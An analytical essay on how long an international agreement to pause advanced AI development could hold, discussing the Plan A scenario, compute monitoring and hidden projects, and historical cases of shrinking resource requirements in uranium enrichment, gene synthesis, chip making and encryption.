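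Monitoring creates security risks as well as financial costs. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that records of how a country uses its chips can reveal its military projects, its bottlenecks and how quickly it could expand. Better analysis of these records makes violations easier to find but also reveals more secrets, so a government may become less willing to share its records as monitoring improves. Gan does not account for this risk. Including it would shorten the estimate of how long an agreement could hold, unless engineers could find a way to prove compliance without revealing anything else.

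### The five-year pause in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, let AI improve under supervision until it matches top human experts, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Its authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

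The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But this comparison overstates the gap in one respect, because compute quadruples every year in Gan's model and grows only about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year in Plan A between 2034 and 2040. If slower growth delayed Gan's date proportionally, the middle of that range would put the date near month 57, close to the end of the pause. Gan's result for faster growth suggests that the delay would be somewhat shorter.

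Other features of Plan A would shorten the window. The plan deliberately lets other countries catch up with the leader, and closely matched rivals have less time to respond. Its pause would also start at a much higher level of AI ability than Gan's, and Gan assumes that AI at that level makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. Gan's model is therefore not enough to determine whether a five-year pause would last, but it shows what negotiators would need to know.

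Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, reports the scenario's estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be located and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under the plan, regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs and limit improvements in method, because a secret project can copy published methods but not chips.

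A hidden project could still be large. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the team's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is more than Colossus 2 had in late 2026, and China would need at least 150 sites to keep each below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A therefore depends on such a project being far slower than the legal ones. Team members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

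The growth of legal data centres is also a danger, because the extra compute would speed up AI progress if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute in Plan A's scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. A year's progress might therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Gan assumes that tenfold more compute makes research only about three times as fast. If Plan A's estimate is right, the response window could be far shorter than Gan's several months.

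Plan A relies on the threat of destroying a cheating country's data centres. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep working. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal breaks down, the aim is to return both countries to roughly where they were before it.

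Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation fast enough and, above all, that a government would carry out the threat. The government would lose its own data centres and probably much of its industry by doing so. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, which would stop the growth of compute and let methods improve slowly. That would leave less hardware for a sudden race, but secret projects could obtain the better methods more easily, and Davidson thinks the resulting AI would probably be less safe. Governments could at least switch to Plan A later, whereas they would struggle to give up data centres they had already built.

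### Estimates of a decade or more

Alexander thinks an agreement should achieve its purpose within "a decade or two" because political support may collapse, secret projects keep advancing, and better technology eventually puts dangerous training within reach of university-scale hardware. At that point, he argues, countries that do not trust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. On political support, he cites the American-Russian START treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years.

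His third limit could arrive sooner than he expects. Suppose a violation needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and would fit on university hardware once it needed only 16. The compute needed would have to fall 6,250-fold, which would take less than four years if it fell tenfold a year and about eight if it halved every eight months. It would take twenty years if the compute needed fell about 1.55-fold a year, which is close to the lowest of the measured estimates, which came from small models and public methods.

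The other long estimates also rely on slow progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that is meant to last "potentially decades" and would restrict research as well as chips. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, suggests that severe limits on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant proposes dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, and expects rebuilding them and training leading models again to take 10 to 20 years.

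A reply to the second proposal describes a hypothetical secret project with 100,000 chips that improves its methods 10-fold to 100-fold in about ten years. This could bring the project within a few years of automating AI research while everyone else had stopped. The assumed rate of improvement, 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, is far slower than Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress. The other participant answers that AI chips probably wear out after about five years, so a project that could not replace them might not last long enough.

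These participants may be right that a halt would slow research this much, because large experiments would be illegal and many of the most valuable past improvements helped mainly at large scale. But one critic in the same discussion thinks researchers will probably discover a far more efficient method that runs on modest hardware, and Plan A would let them publish their ideas. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden breakthroughs made with far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. That is useful evidence that a ban could hold for a few years, but weaker evidence that it could hold for decades, since one such breakthrough could end it.

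### How long is long enough

An agreement does not have to last forever if people use the time to make advanced AI safe. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives this as the reason Plan A does not rely on a permanent pause, which it predicts would collapse within years or decades. The longer such a pause continued, the greater the risk that a secret project would succeed.

Gan's simulation suggests that even a short pause could achieve a great deal:

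| Length of mutual pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, with both countries racing | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

On these figures, an agreement that lasted about 19 months would provide most of the benefit. But the simulation assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% in a race. The simulation also relies on a forecaster's judgment of how quickly safety research reduces risk, so the table is weak evidence that two years would be enough.

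Kokotajlo expects to need much longer. He thinks human researchers alone probably could not solve the problem in a decade. He finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. This is why Plan A allows AI to reach the level of top experts before pausing development. If the problem remained unsolved in 2040, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely, but the countries would still have to detect secret projects as the compute needed for them fell.

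Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which countries only warn each other before large training runs. He thinks monitoring compute is defensible in the near term, but that compute will not remain a reliable guide to capability, so governments should test and revise their methods in short cycles. Seismologists spent two decades developing ways to verify a nuclear test ban, and he thinks verification methods for AI are needed sooner than that.

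It is harder to buy enough time for defences than for one developer to make its own AI safe. When an agreement ends because violations have become too small to detect, many groups may be close to obtaining the forbidden capability, and defences would have to work against all of them, including those that ignore the safety methods developed during the pause. Software companies might fix enough flaws in a few years to withstand a particular kind of cyberattack, but protection against engineered diseases could take much longer, so the same agreement might last long enough for one danger but not the other.

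## Why footprints shrink, and where the cases differ

Most estimates of how long an AI agreement could hold assume that dangerous capabilities will take fewer and fewer resources to reach. That assumption is safer if whatever made footprints shrink in the past still applies. The shrinkage has six likely causes. Later developers can skip the approaches that failed, and they know that the goal is possible. A better process can replace brute force. The necessary parts and skills can become commercially available. Somebody may publish, sell or steal the knowledge. A newcomer may also be able to start from someone else's finished product.

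| Capability | First footprint | Later footprint | Main point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | K-25, 1945: 44 acres, about 12,000 staff | Small centrifuge plant, 1960s: a cafeteria-sized hall, a few dozen staff | Inspections, tracking of centrifuge parts |
| Making a gene | Khorana's group, 1965 to 1970: a team of chemists, up to five years | Online order, 2026: about a week, from seven cents per base pair | Screening by suppliers |
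| Training a model as good as GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020: at least $4.6 million of computing | Mosaic, 2022: about a tenth of the price | AI chips and large data centres |
| Building a model that is good at mathematics | Alibaba's base model, 2024: about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | s1, 2025: 16 H100s for 26 minutes, added to Alibaba's model | The decision to release weights |

Some rows are fairer comparisons than others. The two training runs in the third row produced models of about the same ability, but K-25 supplied uranium for an arsenal, while the small plant would supply enough for a few weapons. The last row counts only what the s1 team added to an existing model.

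### Skipping the failures and knowing it can work

The Manhattan Project built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, but a country repeating the work would have needed only one. Savings from not having to try several methods are hard to measure in DNA synthesis or AI, because published costs usually cover only the attempt that worked.

The Soviet bomb is a better test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), written with Graham Spinardi, reports that the description gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, had to explain why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing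 many times that number.

Britain also underestimated the job, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its first plan, in 1944, was for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Both countries had to create a nuclear industry as well as a bomb, and other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the figures don't show how much work copying alone took. Still, they suggest that knowing which approaches to skip saves less work than one might expect when the remaining work is physical.

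The knowledge that something is possible takes no effort to pass on, and nobody can withdraw it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that today's bomb builders already know that a bomb can work. American leaders were unsure, so Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, consulted three successive scientific committees before he asked President Roosevelt to approve a full effort in October 1941. The first chain reaction came 14 months later. Germany decided at about the same time not to mount an equivalent project.

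Proof of this kind changes who tries and how much money they can raise, but not how much electricity or equipment they need. In AI, others seem to respond to it very quickly, since several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Releasing a model shows that it can be built, so an agreement could delay the proof only by stopping the first developer.

### Better methods and ordinary parts

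A better process reduces the electricity and equipment needed for a given amount of work. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, and faster chemistry allowed machines to do most of what Khorana's group did by hand. In AI, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of somewhere between 2 and 50 each year.

The timing differs, though. Enrichment had one change of method that was decisive for weapons. Commercial centrifuges have improved enormously since the 1960s, but a small weapons programme doesn't need the improvements. Kemp's study showed that enrichment could spread for decades without further progress in enrichment, because ordinary industry became able to build the basic centrifuge.

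Companies can also build the necessary skill into products they sell. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, has a similar history. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody from Berkeley. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

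AI developers can already rent chips and download most of the software they need. But commerce can make a capability easy to buy while leaving very few sellers, which is how DNA suppliers and AI chip makers became checkpoints. Centrifuge parts are harder to control because many workshops can now make them.

### Copying knowledge and copying products

Leaks clearly help, but less than the phrase "stealing the bomb" implies. Khan took centrifuge drawings from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and Fuchs passed material to Moscow. MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which each new group has to re-create by practice. They see no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it the first time.

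Their most striking case is the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but the laboratory's first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the failures are weaker evidence that copying is hard than they seem. Dennis adds a case in which the recipients did try to copy. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint in 1982, but it seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's work.

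China reportedly also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which let Pakistan skip enrichment, the hardest step. But the transfer reduced China's own supply, and Pakistan could not make more than two bombs from it.

A file of model weights has neither limit. Whoever shares it keeps a copy, and every recipient can share it too. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. The people who downloaded them did not need to know how Meta had trained the model.

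DNA falls in between. Copying a gene in cells takes almost no resources, but someone still has to keep the cells alive and make the gene work in them.

The main causes therefore differ from case to case. In enrichment, some of the change came from building a smaller plant, and most of the rest came from a better process and ordinary engineering. In DNA synthesis, most of the change since the 1980s came from commerce. In AI, better methods and finished models both matter a great deal, and finished models have no real equivalent in enrichment.

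### Speed, skill and moving targets

The cases also moved at very different speeds. K-25 was running in 1945, and Kemp thinks the technical barrier to centrifuges had disappeared by the end of the 1980s, more than forty years later. Made-to-order genes cost about $10 per base pair around 2000, thirty years after Khorana made his first gene. In AI, an open-weight model matches a new ability roughly two to ten months after it first appears.

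That last figure measures how soon another well-funded company gives away a comparable model. A small group might still be unable to train one by then. Matching GPT-3 for a tenth of the price took two years, which is still fast compared with the other cases. But the shorter delay is the relevant one for someone who only wants to use or modify a model.

The cases also differ in how long skill lasts. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", which delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive but doesn't stop it. At the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 weapons designers with fully developed judgment, and training each one took roughly ten years. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the world could lose this kind of skill, and that building the weapons again would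 then partly mean inventing them again.

Enrichment in the United States gives this some support. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DUECE to restore US uranium enrichment capability* describes nearly a decade of work on new centrifuges for the government's defence needs, in the town where the K-25 enrichment plant once stood. A development facility for making the centrifuges opened there in January 2026, and a pilot plant will follow elsewhere in Tennessee. The laboratory wants a modern centrifuge rather than a basic 1960s design, so the time it has taken overstates how hard it would be to repeat the old work. Even so, the United States could not simply resume enrichment from its old records, although it had pioneered the technology.

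A trained model will be able to do in twenty years whatever it can do today, as long as somebody keeps the file and a machine to run it. But the file contains only the model's own skill. In the trial with 153 novices, models that answered written questions well did not make people competent at laboratory work, so tacit knowledge can still be an obstacle in steps that people have to do by hand.

The goal may also change over time. The amount of uranium needed for a first bomb is fixed, so an old centrifuge is still good enough, but a country that wants the best fighter aircraft has to match whatever its rivals are building now. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China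 struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite cyber espionage and a global market in components.

This seems to contradict Kemp's finding because the two studies examined different goals. Kemp asked who could build a good enough machine, while Gilli and Gilli asked who could equal the leader. AI involves both problems, so matching an old model can get cheaper while keeping up with the newest ones gets more expensive.

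### Chip making as a counter-example

Footprints do not always shrink. Chip making, for example, has moved toward larger factories instead of spreading to small ones. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also described a rule he called Rock's law, after the investor Arthur Rock. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), the rule is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which is about 19% a year, or 32-fold in twenty years.

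Published estimates of the cost of a single advanced chip factory range from $10–20 billion, in a white paper from the think tank ICLE, to $20–30 billion, in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The higher range fits recent investment better. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company committed that sum to at least four more factories and some packaging plants, which is at most $25 billion per factory. TSMC's total capital spending could reach $64 billion this year. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) reports that TSMC is also considering a site in Texas, where construction would last from 2027 to 2031.

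Much of the money is spent on precision. One of ASML's newest lithography machines costs more than $400 million, about twice what Tom's Hardware gives as the price of an earlier type. Each generation of chips also needs several new technologies to work together on schedule. Only a company with very large sales can keep the equipment in use enough to recover its cost. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says these costs have long made it almost impossible for a smaller company to manufacture a new chip design itself.

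Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, but over the same period the number of operations AI hardware can do per dollar has typically quadrupled. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations a developer needs. So an input can become harder to make while the capability that depends on it becomes easier to reach. Falling training costs are therefore not evidence that anyone will soon be able to make AI chips in a small factory.

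Hardware improvements may be shrinking footprints more slowly than before. A Google analysis cited by Tom's Hardware found that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the chip generation that entered mass production around 2012. Since then, gains in operations per dollar have probably depended more on chip design and simpler arithmetic.

Chip making is only a partial counter-example, because Rock's law describes the cost of staying at the frontier. Making an older chip is a fixed goal and may well have become easier. But ASML is still the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Knowing that these machines work has not enabled its rivals to build them, even though governments have strong reasons to want their own. This helps with tracking chips, so long as violating an agreement still requires advanced ones.

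### The general claim in the literature

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known treatment of falling barriers to destruction. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main thought experiment supposes that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could hardly have kept this secret, since other scientists would have made the same discovery, and the materials were too common to confiscate.

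Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited means of solving global problems, and people have varied motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade.

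Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis doesn't require a trend, since a single bad discovery would be enough, so the history of enrichment is only indirect evidence for it. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that bombs were hard to make, and Kemp's study suggests that making them has become easier for governments. But a plant with several dozen staff and a supply of uranium is still much harder to get than the battery and sheet of glass in Bostrom's thought experiment.

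For DNA, Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored suppliers provide synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a machine. This resembles the screening system that governments are now trying to extend to benchtop machines. For a general defence against black balls, he thinks the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere, which is far more intrusive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, did claim that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half, in a remark quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* If that were literally true, the threshold would take 22.5 years to fall from 160 to 145, and about forty times as many people would then be above it, because scores above 160 are so rare.

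Yudkowsky's "law" is a joke on Moore's law, and its rate isn't based on data. It also assumes that intelligence is the bottleneck, which is doubtful. When readers discussed the remark on Schneier on Security in 2015, one replied that he could probably find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb but could not get the materials. Hymans would add good management to the requirements, and Vogel would add years of practice. A single number for intelligence leaves out the inputs that governments have controlled most successfully.

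### Whether encryption is the better comparison

A 2025 LessWrong essay argues that AI resembles cryptography more than nuclear weapons. Like an encryption method, a model is expensive to design but almost free to copy, and ordinary businesses want it.

The US government dominated strong encryption for about thirty years after the Second World War, partly because encryption then required special machines or mainframes that cost millions of dollars. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers had found the same method a few years earlier, but keeping it secret did not stop the MIT researchers from finding it too.

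Until around 1990, RSA ran too slowly to be practical on the computers ordinary people could buy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that used RSA, and copies soon spread abroad. American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so the government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The government also promoted a chip called Clipper that would have let officials with legal authority decrypt messages. Few people wanted one when free software offered the same protection without official access. In 2000 the government relaxed most of its export rules on encryption.

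Governments cannot recall a model once somebody releases its weights, just as they could not recall the encryption program PGP. The history of RSA encryption also shows that keeping a method secret may only delay its discovery by others. The essay adds that falling training costs make theft easier, because more companies will own powerful models and some will protect them badly.

The encryption case is a poorer guide to training a new leading model. PGP ran on computers that millions of people already owned, whereas frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips from very few factories. Controls on encryption failed once consumer hardware was good enough to run it, but consumer hardware can't yet handle large training runs. The essay's projection also has costs eventually levelling off, with hardware gains ending at about 250-fold and gains from algorithms at about 10,000-fold.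 Together, those gains would still make training about 2.5 million times cheaper.

Encryption also mostly protects people. Banks, software companies and civil liberties groups wanted it, and their opposition made the controls much harder to defend. A model that helped people cause mass harm would have fewer defenders. But governments would rarely face such a clear choice, because the same model might also write software and help design medicines. The hardware that trains a model is therefore more like enrichment, while the finished file is more like encryption.

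### Capabilities that never became cheap

Centrifuges, synthetic genes and PGP are popular examples because they became cheap. Writers on proliferation have less reason to discuss technologies that stayed expensive, so a collection of examples can make it seem that footprints always shrink. But the United States is still the only country to have landed people on the Moon, more than fifty years after it first did so.

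Some enrichment methods failed too. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* reports that an American company abandoned the US laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. It also describes a long list of enrichment processes that never became commercially viable. The Manhattan Project tried four methods, and only the centrifuge, which it dropped, later became the basis of small plants. Someone who picked one of the four at random in 1944 and predicted that it would shrink would probably have been wrong.

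Estimating how often footprints shrink requires a list of difficult capabilities drawn up before anyone knew which ones would come to need less infrastructure. Neither Bostrom's paper nor the essay on cryptography starts from such a list. How fast footprints shrank in one field is also weak evidence about how fast they will shrink in another.

This bias matters less for a goal that people can reach in several ways. A violator can choose the cheapest method, so the cost of enriched uranium fell even though most enrichment methods failed. AI developers also have many routes to a given ability, so the strength of an agreement that bans the ability depends on how well it controls the easiest route.

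But violators do not always choose the easiest route. Iraq's secret programme enriched uranium with calutrons, the electromagnetic machines used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, more than forty years after the Americans had switched to other methods. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misread the programme partly because they assumed Iraq would start where other countries had left off. Inspectors who look only for the newest and smallest kind of plant can miss a violator who builds an older kind.
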